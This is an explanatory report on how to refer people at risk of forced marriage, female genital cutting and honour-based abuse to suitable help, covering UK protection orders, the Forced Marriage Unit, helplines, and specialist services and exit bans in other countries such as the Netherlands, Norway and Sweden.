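# Referring people to the right help across countries for forced marriage, female genital cutting and honour-based abuse

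## What are these three harms, and what makes a referral accurate?

Forced marriage, female genital cutting and honour-based abuse are forms of violence and coercion in which the danger usually comes from a person's own relatives. Some countries have government units, court orders and specialist helplines for people who face these harms. Others have only a general domestic violence line, the police, or no service at all. Referral means directing a person to a named service that can help and telling them how to reach it. Choosing the right service requires some knowledge of the harm, whether the referral comes from a teacher, a nurse, a friend or an AI chatbot.

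A marriage is forced when one or both people do not, or cannot, freely consent. Those who cannot consent include children, and adults whose disability or illness leaves them unable to make the decision. In an arranged marriage, the families may do just as much of the choosing and planning, but both partners remain free to refuse. Under *The Right to Choose* (2022), an easy-read version of British guidance for professionals, a marriage is forced even if only one partner is unwilling. The useful question is therefore what would happen if either partner said no. An arranged engagement can become a forced one when one partner has second thoughts and the family goes ahead anyway.

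Female genital cutting (FGC) means cutting, removing or injuring the external female genitals for non-medical reasons. Laws and official titles call it female genital mutilation, or FGM. Many of the girls at risk are under five, according to the heads of six UN bodies in UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026). Children that young won't call a helpline themselves, so the person who needs the referral is more likely to be the girl's mother, an older sister or a teacher.

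Honour-based abuse means violence, threats or control, usually by relatives, meant to protect or restore a family's or community's perceived honour. The abuse can take almost any form. In *So-called honour-based abuse* (2023), the UK Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee concluded that its motive identifies it, as does the usual collusion or approval of family or community members. The committee added that it can happen in any community and is not a mainstream practice of any religion or culture.

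The International Commission of Jurists' *Causes, forms and manifestations of harmful practices* reproduces a 2014 list of what counts as dishonour, written by the two UN committees that oversee the treaties on women's and children's rights. The list includes sex before marriage, refusing an arranged marriage, marrying without parental consent, adultery, seeking a divorce, wearing clothes the community disapproves of and working outside the home. Relatives may also attack a girl because someone has sexually assaulted her. The United Kingdom's new statutory definition, quoted in Forced Marriage Research's *Government Action on Honour-Based Abuse* (2026), also covers abuse over what a relative thinks a person may do in future.

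The three harms can meet when someone refuses a marriage, which is on the committees' list. Payzee Mahmod, a campaigner whose statement the UK government published, survived a child marriage and honour-based abuse, and lost her sister Banaz to an "honour" killing. In a hypothetical family, an aunt might plan to have the youngest daughter cut over the summer holidays, while the eldest faces threats from her brothers for refusing to marry the cousin her parents chose. British officials would class all of this as honour-based abuse, but services are more specialised, and a clinic for women who have undergone FGC is not set up to stop a wedding. The eldest daughter's call about her own marriage may also be an outsider's only chance to learn that her sister is at risk.

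### How many people

The newest global estimate of forced marriage is that 22 million people were living in one on any given day in 2021. It comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the campaign group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). IOM's *50 Million People Worldwide in Modern Slavery* describes a significant rise over the preceding five years. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* explains that the survey data came from 75 countries, so the figure for the rest of the world is an extrapolation. The estimate covers only people already in forced marriages and leaves out those who will soon face one but could still avoid it.

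The usual figure for FGC is 230 million girls and women alive today who have undergone it. It dates from March 2024, when UNICEF's *Over 230 million girls and women alive today have been subjected to* (2024) put the increase since 2016 at 30 million, or 15 per cent. The UN statement of February 2026 repeats the 2024 figure and adds that an estimated 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026. The total is growing even though the practice is becoming less common, because population growth has outrun the decline. UNFPA, the UN agency for sexual and reproductive health, reports that one girl in three now undergoes FGC, compared with one in two about three decades ago. That trend is based on data from only about a third of the countries where people practise FGC, and there are reports of FGC from 94 countries.

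The same UN bodies offer no comparable figure for honour-based abuse. Their closest estimate is that partners and relatives killed about 47,000 women and girls in 2025, 60 per cent of all intentional killings of women and girls that year, according to *Five women killed every hour by partners or family members* (2026), a UN News report in Global Issues. That estimate includes women killed for reasons unrelated to honour. It leaves out male victims and anyone whom relatives threatened, beat or locked up but did not kill.

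The previous year's edition, *Femicides in 2024* (2025), by UNODC (the UN's crime and drugs office) and UN Women, describes the weaknesses of the method. Many countries supply no data, so the statisticians estimate the missing values. They estimated about 50,000 deaths for 2024, within a range of 44,400 to 55,500. The 2025 figure is inside that range, so the apparent fall is not evidence that fewer women died. Partners committed 64 per cent of these killings in Europe and 69 per cent in the Americas. Fathers, brothers, uncles, in-laws and other members of the household committed the rest, about a third. Nobody can make this breakdown for Africa, Asia and Oceania. UNODC and UN Women also acknowledge that researchers know far less about what precedes a killing by a relative than about what precedes a killing by a partner.

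Police records are also incomplete. Forces in England and Wales recorded 3,145 honour-based offences in the latest year, up 7 per cent, according to the Home Office's *Crackdown on ‘honour’-based abuse accelerated* (2026). The ministry has acknowledged that such records probably capture only a small proportion of the abuse. The rise may reflect more abuse or just more reporting.

### Why a general domestic violence line may fail

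UN Women found that 23 per cent of women who have experienced physical or sexual violence seek help of any kind, from 16 per cent in Asia to 40 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and that 7 per cent report it to the police. These figures cover violence against women in general, and they count help from family. Someone whose family is the threat has lost the source of help that many other victims try first.

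The British MPs collected the reasons victims of honour-based abuse give for keeping quiet. They fear that the police will prosecute their parents, that they will bring shame on the household, that the danger will grow, and that they will have to leave everyone they know. Some cannot get to a phone unobserved, or are already abroad. Some do not know that what is happening is wrong, because everyone around them treats it as normal. Karma Nirvana's *Helpline* page gives a rough sense of how common the fear is. The charity, which runs a British line for honour-based abuse, counted 2,962 cases in 2023/24 and 1,930 entries under "feared repercussions". Families can also keep victims away from people they might tell. Surrey SCP's *Forced marriage*, a local child protection manual from southern England, warns that relatives often take a child out of school before a marriage so that she cannot tell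 her friends, and that disabled people who rely on their family for care may have hardly anyone else to tell.

When such a person does make contact, a general domestic violence line can be a reasonable referral. Karma Nirvana describes honour-based abuse as a form of domestic abuse, so most general lines nominally cover it, and they may be the best option where no specialist service exists. But an adviser may assume that the abuser is one violent partner, and suggest that the victim turn to her mother or stay with her brother. That advice is usually good, but if her mother and brother are involved in the abuse, it sends her back to them.

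Professionals still seem to make this mistake. In March 2026 a British minister promised the House of Lords that official guidance would leave front-line staff in no doubt that several perpetrators can carry out honour-based abuse together, which suggests that some staff don't already assume this (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The researchers Aisha Gill and Sundari Anitha had told the MPs' inquiry about similar confusion in their 2017 work with Hertfordshire Police. They found that officers had logged an unknown share of honour-based cases as general domestic abuse, and had left others without a domestic abuse flag when they probably needed one. As a result, only some cases went routinely to the local meetings where agencies share information about people at high risk.

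Relatives may also be spread over two or three countries. A father can hold the victim's passport while an uncle in another country books the wedding hall. Freedom Charity's *What the New CPS Guidance on Honour-Based Abuse Means* reports that guidance for British prosecutors now names immigration-related exploitation and transnational marriage abandonment, in which a husband or his family leaves a wife stranded abroad. An adviser who knows every refuge in the county may still not know which embassy to call.

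Calling for help can also increase the danger. Research on killings by partners has long identified separation, actual or pending, as a time of danger. In honour-based abuse, relatives may also see telling an outsider about family matters as a fresh disgrace, which adds to the offence for which they mean to punish her. This is why the Scottish Government's *Forced Marriage Practitioner Guidance* (2014) tells staff that they may get only one chance to speak to the person. It tells them to see her alone and immediately, even if others have come with her, and to promise not to pass anything to her family, friends or community.

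### What decides which service fits

Five facts do most of the work, and a referral made without them is partly a guess.

A person's current location largely determines which police, courts and shelters can act, and often which phone numbers will connect. The name of the country may not be enough, because one country can contain several jurisdictions with their own laws and services, such as Scotland and England in the UK. Language is a poor clue to location, since someone who writes in English about a wedding in Lahore could be in Leeds, in Lahore or in transit.

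Nationality matters most once she is abroad, because consular assistance, the help a state gives its own nationals through its embassies, depends on her passport. A second passport can complicate it. Immigration status also matters at home. If her right to stay depends on her husband, leaving him may put it at risk, so she needs a service that can advise on both the abuse and her immigration status.

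Age moves a person from one system to another. A child's case generally goes to child protection, where professionals may have a legal duty to report, while an adult can usually decide for herself whom to tell. Neither group is marginal. Of the 302 cases that the British government's Forced Marriage Unit handled in 2022, 29 per cent concerned people aged 17 or under. (And 22 per cent concerned men or boys, for whom a women's refuge is no use.)

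The relatives may plan to do the harm in a different country from the one she is in, in which case the aim is to prevent the journey. A court may be able to use a protection order to make the relatives hand over her passport, or the authorities may be able to use an exit ban to stop her from being taken out of the country. Neither step helps much if the wedding is to take place in the country where she already is.

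The right referral depends partly on how soon the harm is likely to happen. If it is six weeks away, a specialist adviser and a lawyer have time to prepare a court application. Someone whose flight is tonight needs immediate help, usually from the emergency services.

For example, a seventeen-year-old in Leeds has British and Pakistani nationality, and her parents have booked flights to Pakistan for Saturday. Before she leaves, she needs the police and a court in England. Once she is in Pakistan, English police can no longer visit her. An English court can still order her relatives to bring her back, because a forced marriage protection order can cover conduct abroad, but the order is harder to enforce against relatives who stay in Pakistan. The British consulate may also be less able to help, because the local authorities can treat her as their own citizen. Of the five facts, only her location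 has changed, but she now needs people who can act in Pakistan as well as a court in England.

### Five tests of an accurate referral

With those facts in hand, anyone can check a contact against five conditions. It has to meet all of them.

1. **The service exists and answers.** A number can have the right length and a plausible area code and never have belonged to any helpline; AI chatbots sometimes produce such numbers. A real line that nobody staffs fails too. Karma Nirvana says that it tries to pick up within 55 seconds and otherwise sends callers to voicemail.

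2. **Its details are current.** Charities close, merge and change their numbers. Opening hours belong here as well: Karma Nirvana lists Monday to Friday, nine to five, which is no help to a girl whose flight leaves on Saturday unless she also has somewhere else to turn.

3. **It serves this person in this place.** The service has to accept someone of her age, sex and immigration status, where she is at that moment. A British helpline may listen kindly to a caller in Nairobi and still be unable to send anyone to her door.

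4. **Its remit covers this harm.** A remit is the range of people, places and kinds of harm that a service is set up to deal with. A line for marital disputes may be excellent at its job and have no one who has ever dealt with FGC.

5. **Using it does not alert the people she fears.** Small habits count here. Karma Nirvana asks anyone who leaves a message to give the safest time to ring back, and callers can withhold their number.

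A contact can meet the first four conditions and still do harm. Suppose a sixteen-year-old says that her parents are planning her wedding, and someone gives her the number of the town's child protection office. The office exists and answers its phone, the number is correct, it serves every child in the town, and its duties include forced marriage. But its staff respond to a report by first phoning the parents, who learn that she has talked and bring the wedding forward.

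The same number might have been a good one for another girl, if the danger came from an uncle and her parents would have protected her. The people who compile a directory can check in advance that a line exists and that its details are current, but whether it is safe depends on whom the caller is afraid of, so somebody has to ask her.

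## What protection does the United Kingdom offer?

The United Kingdom has a government unit for forced marriage, court orders designed to prevent forced marriage and FGC, and a specialist helpline for honour-based abuse. These developed separately, and each has its own rules about who can use it. A student in Birmingham on a visa, a schoolgirl in Glasgow and a British woman stuck at her uncle's house in Sylhet could each use a different part of the system.

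### The Forced Marriage Unit

The Home Office and the foreign ministry jointly run the Forced Marriage Unit. Its staff answer a public helpline and email inbox, train professionals and take on individual cases. Inside the UK they help anyone, whatever their nationality. Abroad, they give consular assistance only to British nationals, including dual nationals (Forced Marriage Unit, 2026). The student in Birmingham can therefore ring the Unit from there about her parents' plans, but she can't count on its help once she has gone home to Dhaka for the holidays. Like her, a quarter of the people the Unit helped in 2025 were not British.

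The rule for FGC is narrower. According to the notes to the Forced Marriage Unit's statistics for 2025, the NSPCC, a children's charity, handles cases in the UK, while the Unit can help British nationals who are overseas. A teacher in Bristol who fears that a pupil will be cut there by relatives should ring the NSPCC. If the girl is British and already in the Gambia, the Unit can take the case. If she is still in Bristol but has a flight booked, it is less clear who takes the case, because one note refers to cases with "an overseas angle" and another to nationals who are overseas. All 15 of the Unit's FGC cases in 2025 concerned someone already abroad, so the NSPCC or the police look like the better first call. Neither service is well suited to a grown woman who fears being cut in Britain, so the police and the courts matter more for her.

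The Unit received 1,295 contacts in 2025. In 889, people wanted general information, such as how to annul an old marriage, and staff pointed them to other sources. The other 406 became cases of "tailored assistance", in which someone gave the Unit specific details about a person at risk or already married.

Of those 406 cases, 163 (40 per cent) concerned someone aged 17 or under, and 87 of these children were 15 or younger. The youngest often face no imminent wedding, but relatives may have promised them for a future marriage, or an older sibling may be the one in direct danger. Another 75 cases concerned people who might lack the mental capacity to consent, nearly two-thirds of them men. In 24 cases, relatives were pressing someone to sponsor a spouse's visa. The number of cases with no foreign element rose to 58 from 15 the year before, so looking only for trips abroad will miss some forced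 marriages.

Victims made only 14 per cent of the referrals. Social services made 28 per cent, the Home Office 16, the police 13 and schools 6. Most people therefore reach the Unit because a professional noticed something and knew where to ring. Only seven cases, about 2 per cent of the total, came from Scotland, which has about 8 per cent of the UK's population. The Unit doesn't offer training aimed at Scottish professionals, although some join its sessions, so the low figure may reflect referral habits as much as the amount of forced marriage.

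The number of cases rose by 69 per cent, from 240 in 2024, but the Unit also replaced its "advice and support" category with a broader one, "tailored assistance". The total had earlier fallen from 1,355 in 2019 to 337 in 2021, partly because staff began to record general enquiries separately and partly because of the pandemic. Neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of how common forced marriage is.

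For the latest year, the total number of contacts is a better guide because it doesn't change when a call is moved from one category to another. Aneeta Prem (2026), in *FGM and forced marriage protection orders work. The danger is delay*, gives the 2024 total as 812, including 572 general enquiries. Both numbers rose by more than half in 2025, which relabelling alone can't explain. More outreach could explain the rise, as could publicity about the new minimum marriage age in England and Wales. The Unit acknowledges it has no data to explain the increase.

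### How to get a protection order

The family court in England and Wales can make forced marriage protection orders, available since 2008, and FGM protection orders, available since 2015. Both are civil orders, so a judge can protect someone without anyone prosecuting her relatives. This matters to victims who keep quiet because they don't want their parents put on trial.

A seventeen-year-old in Leeds whose parents plan to take her to Pakistan for a forced marriage can apply for a forced marriage protection order herself. An adult known as a "next friend" can help her, but she doesn't need one if she has a lawyer or the court agrees. Her local authority can apply for her without the court's permission, but a teacher, friend or aunt needs permission first. According to Gill and Anitha (2025), the court can also start the process itself. The government's guidance, *Forced marriage protection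 orders*, states that there is no court fee and that legal aid is available.

She fills in a form called FL401A. Freedom Charity's *Forced Marriage Protection Order Guide* suggests that she explain what happened, why she believes she is at risk and what she wants the court to do. She doesn't need a wedding date or a history of violence to apply. Threatening messages, sudden travel plans and restrictions on her movements are useful evidence. The charity checked the guide's instructions for the form in October 2026.

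If she doesn't want her relatives to learn where she is staying, she can put her address on form C8 and leave it off the main form. Freedom Charity warns that C8 protects contact details but doesn't automatically hide the applicant's identity. The government's page on the other order, *Get a female genital mutilation protection order*, says applicants will not have to reveal their identity. Someone whose safety depends on staying anonymous should ask the court, before filing anything, whether their identity will be hidden.

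The relatives, whom the court calls respondents, normally receive the papers before the hearing. Because the flight is on Saturday, that warning could be the most dangerous part of the process. She can therefore ask for an order "without notice" and swear a statement explaining why delay or advance warning would put her at greater risk. The judge may refuse after considering all the circumstances, including the risk of significant harm if the order is delayed.

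Even when a judge agrees to make an order without first notifying the family, the secrecy is temporary. Relatives can commit the crime of breaching an order only if they know about it. The Family Law Act 1996 also requires the court to hear their side as soon as is "just and convenient", at a hearing of which everyone has notice. A without-notice order gives the person it protects time to get somewhere safe before her family finds out, so it is a bad plan to leave her at home when the papers arrive.

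A judge can tailor the order to the danger she faces. It can forbid her parents to take her abroad, make them hand in her passport, ban wedding preparations and restrict their contact with her. It can also bind people who help or encourage them, such as an uncle who booked the hall. Someone who has already been forced to marry can also apply.

She must not deliver the papers to her relatives herself. A court bailiff can do it free of charge. The court emails a copy of the order to the police within 24 hours of sealing it, often before the relatives know it exists. At the later hearing, which is normally private, screens or a video link can spare her from facing them. The judge may then make a short interim order, make one that lasts until somebody asks the court to reconsider it, or accept the relatives' formal promise to behave instead of making an order. Breaking such a promise is contempt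 of court, punishable by up to two years in prison.

Breaching the order is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years, and the police can arrest whoever breaches it without further court action. If the victim doesn't want a criminal case, or prosecutors decline to bring one, she can go back to the family court, where the maximum sentence for contempt is two years. The courts cannot punish the same breach as both a crime and contempt.

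The process for getting an FGM protection order is almost the same. The order can protect a woman or girl who fears being cut or has already been cut, for example by forbidding relatives to block her return to the UK. For an urgent order, she needs a written statement with a formal declaration that it is true, which is a little simpler than swearing a statement before court staff.

Official pages conflict on whether individual applicants may serve a protection order on the respondent themselves. The longer guidance, *Female genital mutilation (FGM) protection orders*, forbids it, but the short page allows it. Leaving service to the court is safer.

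### How many people use them

Courts received 347 applications for forced marriage protection orders in 2025, 13 per cent more than in 2024, according to *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Judges made 765 orders. Orders outnumber applications because one application may cover several sisters and the count includes interim orders and changes to existing ones, so 765 is not the number of people protected.

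The Ministry of Justice's *Family court* (2026) has the most recent figures, published in September. Courts opened 90 forced marriage cases and 20 FGC cases between April and June 2026. The revised totals for 2025 are 349 forced marriage cases and 107 FGC cases.

Comparisons with older research are difficult. Anitha and Gill (2023), in *Understanding Protection and Prevention Responses to Forced Marriage in England and Wales*, put the number of forced marriage orders at roughly 200 to 250 a year since 2014. The ministry has since switched to a different database to improve data quality, as the previous autumn's edition of *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2025) explains, so the jump to 765 does not mean that protection has tripled. Because of the switch, the ministry also no longer publishes who applied, so nobody outside government can tell how often victims manage to use the orders by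 themselves.

### Where the orders fall short

Prem, who works at Freedom Charity and has advised on many of these orders, is sure that they work when professionals act before the harm is done. This is a well-informed judgment, but the court statistics can't confirm it because they record the number of orders, not whether those orders prevented weddings.

In the best research on forced marriage protection orders, Anitha and Gill examined 37 published judgments and 70 police case files from five forces, and interviewed 11 survivors and 42 practitioners. In the University of Bristol's *Pioneering research exposing scale and danger of forced marriages*, Gill calls the orders "a double-edged sword" because they can prevent a forced marriage but can also raise the risk of abduction, assault and rape.

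It is hard to separate the effect of an order from the danger that led someone to seek it, since a family that frightens a daughter into going to court may have turned violent anyway. But an order could also make matters worse, because her relatives learn from the papers that she has taken the family's business to a judge. An order can still be a good idea, but somebody should work out where she will sleep, and who will know the address, before the application goes in.

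An order that bans travel can also fail at the airport. Freedom Charity says Border Force staff have no power to stop a person leaving the UK, although professionals can alert the airport police in an urgent case. The ban therefore depends on the right police officers knowing about it before the person leaves. The order is harder to enforce once the person is abroad.

In its action plan of February 2026, quoted by Prem, the government admitted that family courts and criminal justice agencies do not automatically share information about the two orders, and called this "a shocking gap in the system". This gap can exist despite the guidance about emailing the police within 24 hours, because an email doesn't guarantee that the officer who answers a call on Friday night can see the order, or that the court hears about a later arrest.

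Freedom Charity says the rules on notifying the police changed on 26 October 2026, and it now tells applicants to follow the court's instructions for reaching the correct local force. The official guidance on forced marriage orders, last updated in April 2020, still gives a single national email address. Anyone using that page should check its contact details, including phone numbers, with the court or the service concerned.

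The next attempt to improve how agencies manage existing forced marriage and FGM orders is due in January 2027. The Home Office promised ten "Protection Order Team" sites for this purpose in its announcement of 2 December 2026 on honour-based abuse. These are probably the pilot that the action plan promised for the 2026/27 financial year. With only ten sites, much of England and Wales will continue to work as before, at least at first.

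Court opening hours are another obstacle. The courts that handle these orders usually open Monday to Friday, from ten until four, and their counters may close at two. If someone is in danger outside those hours, the first call is to the police on 999 (checked October 2026).

### Scotland and Northern Ireland

The orders described so far come from the family court of England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts, and the law differs in ways that can change a referral.

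| | England and Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing someone to marry | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| FGC | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Minimum marriage age | 18 | 16 | 16, with parental consent until 18 |
| Forced marriage protection order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FGM protection order | Yes | In a 2020 Act; check whether in force | Yes |

Criminal law is the most uniform part of the UK's protection. According to the government's *Forced marriage resource pack*, a 2014 Act made it an offence to force someone to marry in England, Wales and Scotland, and a 2015 Act did the same in Northern Ireland. The maximum sentence for this offence in England and Wales is seven years. FGC is a crime throughout the UK, under a 2003 Act in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and a 2005 Act in Scotland. The 2003 Act also makes it an offence to help someone from outside the UK to cut a girl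 overseas.

The law on marriage age differs more across the country. In England and Wales nobody under 18 can marry, and arranging a marriage, which is legal for an adult, counts as forcing it when the person is a child. Parents in Carlisle who organise a wedding for their seventeen-year-old daughter therefore commit an offence even if she wants it. If the family lived across the Scottish border in Dumfries, the wedding could be legal if she freely agreed, so an adviser there can't rely on her age and has to find out whether she is free to refuse. The minimum age has long been 16 in both Scotland and Northern Ireland, but ministers in Belfast have proposed raising Northern Ireland's to 18, so the current age there is worth confirming with a registrar.

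Forced marriage protection orders exist in all three UK jurisdictions. Scotland introduced its orders in a 2011 Act. Breaching one is a crime there, as it is in England and Wales, but the maximum sentence is two years rather than five. Scotland also uses a different court and different forms, so the English form FL401A can't be used to apply there.

FGM protection orders may not be available in Scotland. The Scottish Parliament passed an Act in 2020 to introduce them, but several years later ministers had still not brought the relevant sections into force. Before telling anyone in Scotland to apply for an order, an adviser should check on the official legislation website whether those sections are now in force. If they are not, the adviser should refer a girl at risk to the police or her council's child protection team. A chatbot trained mostly on guidance for England could easily tell her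 to apply for an order that Scottish courts cannot yet make.

### The helpline for honour-based abuse

Karma Nirvana's helpline is for people facing honour-based abuse as well as those facing a forced marriage. One example is a 24-year-old woman whose brothers threaten her because she has a boyfriend. She may face no planned wedding and no risk of cutting, and so need neither the Unit nor either of these orders.

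The charity's caseload in 2023/24 was about seven times the number of people the Forced Marriage Unit gave tailored assistance to in 2025. The two organisations define a case differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the charity does much of the everyday work. Its advisers can listen, explain and help someone plan, but they cannot order anyone to hand over a passport, and they work only weekday office hours.

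In the December announcement, the Home Office committed over £1.2 million to the national honour-based abuse helpline and specialist support, without naming the organisation that will run the helpline. Part of the money is for the first national advocacy service for these victims. The Home Office did not say how the money will be split between the helpline and specialist support, or what period it covers, so it is unclear whether the helpline will open for longer hours. The ministry is also spending £290,000, more than double the original budget, on an awareness campaign that will lead more people to call if it works.

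The woman with the threatening brothers may also be able to get a Domestic Abuse Protection Order. These court orders became available across England and Wales on 25 November 2026, and the Home Office expects courts to use them against honour-based abuse in a domestic setting.

### A legal definition

Until 2026 no statute defined honour-based abuse, so police forces, schools and social workers could each define it differently. *New laws to protect victims of ‘honour’- based abuse* reports that the government added a definition to its Crime and Policing Bill in February. The definition applies in England and Wales but not in Scotland. More than 60 charities supported the change. Karma Nirvana had campaigned for it in memory of Fawziyah Javed, a pregnant woman from Leeds whose husband pushed her to her death from Arthur's Seat in Edinburgh in 2021.

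Forced Marriage Research reproduces the text that the House of Lords approved in March. The text sets three conditions. One person must behave abusively towards another. The two must be relatives, present or former partners, people who have a child together, or friends or acquaintances who know each other in person. The abuser must also be motivated, at least partly, by a belief that the victim has done or may do something that both brings shame and breaks the accepted norms of the abuser's community.

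The text covers even a single incident, and the abuse need not be physical. It can include controlling behaviour, spiritual abuse and interference with a person's money. The text also covers a father who gets his nephew to make threats and a husband who hurts the couple's child to punish the mother. The test is the abuser's perception, so a rumour about the victim need not be true.

The definition's main restriction is that it requires a personal connection. A stranger from the same community who has only threatened a woman online seems to fall outside it, unless a relative prompted him to do it. His threats may still be a crime, and a good helpline would presumably take her call.

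The definition of honour-based abuse is meant to help agencies recognise it consistently, and does not create a new offence. The Lords' amendments require ministers to publish guidance on the definition. The Home Office expects police, schools and health services to be able to use the definition and guidance from early 2027, with free online training that it developed with Karma Nirvana. Until then, a caller who mentions "honour-based abuse" to a duty officer or a school secretary may still have to explain what she means.

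## What do other countries with specific laws offer?

Other countries protect people differently. A girl in Gothenburg cannot apply for a forced marriage protection order, but the authorities can forbid anyone to take her out of Sweden. A woman in Melbourne has no order designed for forced marriage either, but she can get a caseworker who will help her find somewhere safe to live. In Houston, a charity may know more about forced marriage than any public office.

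| Country | Forced marriage a specific offence? | FGC a specific offence? | Civil order or exit ban | Specialist service, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, federal | Yes, in state and territory law | Family courts can stop a child's removal; adults use family violence orders | National support programme for anyone in or at risk of a forced marriage |
| Canada | Yes | Yes, as a form of aggravated assault | Peace bond, which can restrict a relative's travel and passport | No national unit; local legal clinics and general violence lines |
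| United States | Not federally; in some states | Yes, federal and in most states | State domestic violence orders | Non-profit organisations; the federal FGC tip line takes crime reports |
| Netherlands | No; prosecuted as coercion | No; prosecuted as assault | General child protection and domestic violence measures | National centre for professionals and for victims abroad; regional centres for everyone else |
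| Norway | Yes | Yes | Exit ban for children | Expert team, school advisers and embassy staff; Red Cross line |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Exit ban for children | Helpline on honour-based abuse; national women's line |
| Denmark | Yes | Yes | Exit ban for children | National centre on honour-related conflicts, for victims, parents and professionals |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | General protection orders; passport refusal to prevent FGC abroad | No national unit; multilingual women's line and regional charities |
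| France | Partly: luring someone abroad for it | Partly: inciting a child to undergo it | Protection order for adults, which can include an exit ban | No national unit; national women's line and specialist associations |

The offences matter most once the harm has happened, or is close enough for the police to step in. The last two columns are usually more useful for a referral. The entries for EU members are the most likely to change soon, because those countries have until June 2027 to make their laws comply with a new directive.

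### Specialist casework in the Netherlands and Norway

The Netherlands has a specialist centre but no specific offence. The government founded the Landelijk Knooppunt Huwelijksdwang en Achterlating (LKHA) in 2015 to work on forced marriage and *achterlating*, or abandonment, which means leaving someone abroad against her will. The centre helps victims who are abroad or whom other services don't cover, and advises professionals on complicated cases.

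A nineteen-year-old in Rotterdam whose parents are planning her wedding would therefore normally start elsewhere. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that women in her position can contact Veilig Thuis ("Safe at Home"), the network of regional centres for domestic violence and child abuse, or the police if they are in immediate danger. Veilig Thuis decides what she needs to be safe and arranges help with her municipality. If she is Dutch and already abroad, she can contact the foreign ministry or the LKHA.

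She doesn't have to know which of those two offices handles what. Both receive reports and exchange information at the start of a case, according to a 2018 ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer. The ministry then plans the work abroad with the embassy, while the LKHA checks the report in the Netherlands and supports the victim's return.

The Dutch system's weak point is that it depends on professionals seeking advice. A school attendance officer who suspects forced marriage or abandonment is supposed to follow the reporting code for domestic violence or honour-based abuse. In the 2023–24 session, ministers were still telling the Tweede Kamer how they planned to encourage professionals to seek advice whenever they had a suspicion, so presumably some do not.

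Some of Norway's specialists, called diversity advisers (formerly minority advisers), work in selected secondary schools and adult education centres in every county. There were 69 in December 2025, according to Bufdir and IMDi's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the joint annual report of Norway's specialist services. A pupil can talk to an adviser during the school day without explaining at home where she has been.

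The advisers are supported by the Expert Team, which has 14 members from seven government directorates, including those for the police, immigration, health and child welfare. The team mostly guides professionals, but victims, relatives and friends can contact it too. For example, if a girl at a school in Drammen tells her adviser that her father has threatened her and that her residence permit depends on him, the adviser can ask the same team about both problems.

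Norway also posts special envoys to its embassies in Amman, Ankara, Islamabad and Nairobi, and they advise other Norwegian missions in their regions. The envoys help Norwegian citizens and people with legal status in Norway, according to *Negative social control and honour based violence* (2026) by IMDi, the country's integration directorate. This is a wider group than the British Forced Marriage Unit can assist abroad.

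In 2025 the Expert Team helped in 1,360 cases, the advisers in 1,101 and the envoys in 384. Adding these figures together could count the same girl more than once, because all three may know her. The advisers and envoys took on more new cases than in 2024. Bufdir and IMDi think this may be because more victims and professionals have heard of the two services.

In Norway, adults who need somewhere to live can stay in secure flats or shared housing for up to nine months. Single people, couples and parents with children can all apply, but there were only 29 places at the end of 2025. Requests came mainly through crisis centres, the police and the diversity advisers. Young people who have broken with their families can also get a mentor, who spends time with them in everyday life and on holidays, according to the Norwegian Government's *Combating Negative Social Control and Honor Based Violence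 in Norway*.

Many schools in Norway don't have an adviser. The advisers are also public employees, who in Norway must report a concern about forced marriage, FGC or honour-based violence against a child to child protection. A girl who wants to talk before anyone makes a report can use the Red Cross line on honour-based abuse, 815 55 201 (official list of April 2026). The Norwegian Government's *Appendices* to its action plan describe the Red Cross phone line and chat as anonymous, but don't describe its email address that way.

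The Expert Team's full international number is +47 47 80 90 50, and the team answers on weekdays from nine to three. The 47 appears twice because the domestic number, 47 80 90 50 (also April 2026), starts with the same two digits as Norway's country code. Someone calling from Pakistan who mistakes the first two digits of the domestic number for the country code will dial two digits too few.

These services developed as government schemes. In March 2026 the Norwegian Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion (2026) proposed a law, mainly to give the Expert Team, the school advisers and the envoys a clear legal framework.

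### Exit bans in Sweden, Norway and Denmark

In July 2020, Sweden introduced an exit ban for children at risk of being taken abroad to marry or undergo FGC. *Ett utvidgat utreseförbud för barn* (2024), from Socialstyrelsen, the national board for health and social services, explains that Sweden widened the ban in June 2024. The ban now covers any trip that carries a tangible risk of serious harm to a child's health or development, such as an "upbringing trip" to discipline a teenager or an attempt to change a child's sexuality.

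Suppose a fifteen-year-old in Gothenburg tells the school nurse that her parents have booked a trip to Iraq and won't say why. The nurse tells social services, and the municipality's social welfare committee can then ask the administrative court for a travel ban. If the family might leave before the court can decide, the committee can impose a temporary ban itself. Neither the girl nor her parents need to agree, so she doesn't have to oppose them openly.

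The committee needs concrete evidence, but it does not have to prove that relatives have arranged a wedding. For example, social services may already know that the family controls her and then hear about a trip with an unclear purpose. Her own fear of the trip can count even if nobody had noticed any abuse before. Socialstyrelsen also gives the example of parents who discover their child's sexuality and quickly plan a trip to their home country.

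Anyone who takes a child out of Sweden in breach of a ban can go to prison for up to two years. The committee must review the ban at least every six months, and it can allow a particular trip if there is no risk of the harm that led to the ban. Social services must go on offering support during a ban, because a girl who stays in Sweden still has to go home to the parents who wanted to send her away.

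A ban works only if someone recognises the danger in time. The Swedish Government's action plan on honour-based abuse, *Handlingsplan mot hedersrelaterat våld och förtryck 2026–2028*, reports that the foreign ministry handled 46 cases in 2025 of people whose relatives had taken them abroad or kept them there. The cases involved 57 children and 29 adults. In 36 of them, social services had already known of at least one of the people involved. Social services may have known of them for another reason, such as problems at school, and had no idea that the family was about to travel. Still, someone might have been able to ask these families about their holiday plans.

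The number of cases fell sharply to 74 in 2024, the first full year of the wider ban. The ban may not have caused the fall, because the numbers are small and had already moved up and down in earlier years. Officials also can't count a child whose relatives took her away without anyone telling the ministry.

Norway has adopted the same general idea. Parliament passed the law in December 2025, and the ban took effect in January 2026, according to Statsforvalteren i Trøndelag's *Beredskapsbrev 2026* (2026), a notice from a county governor. Violations became a crime only on 15 April 2026, so older descriptions of the Norwegian system can be wrong about both the ban and the penalty.

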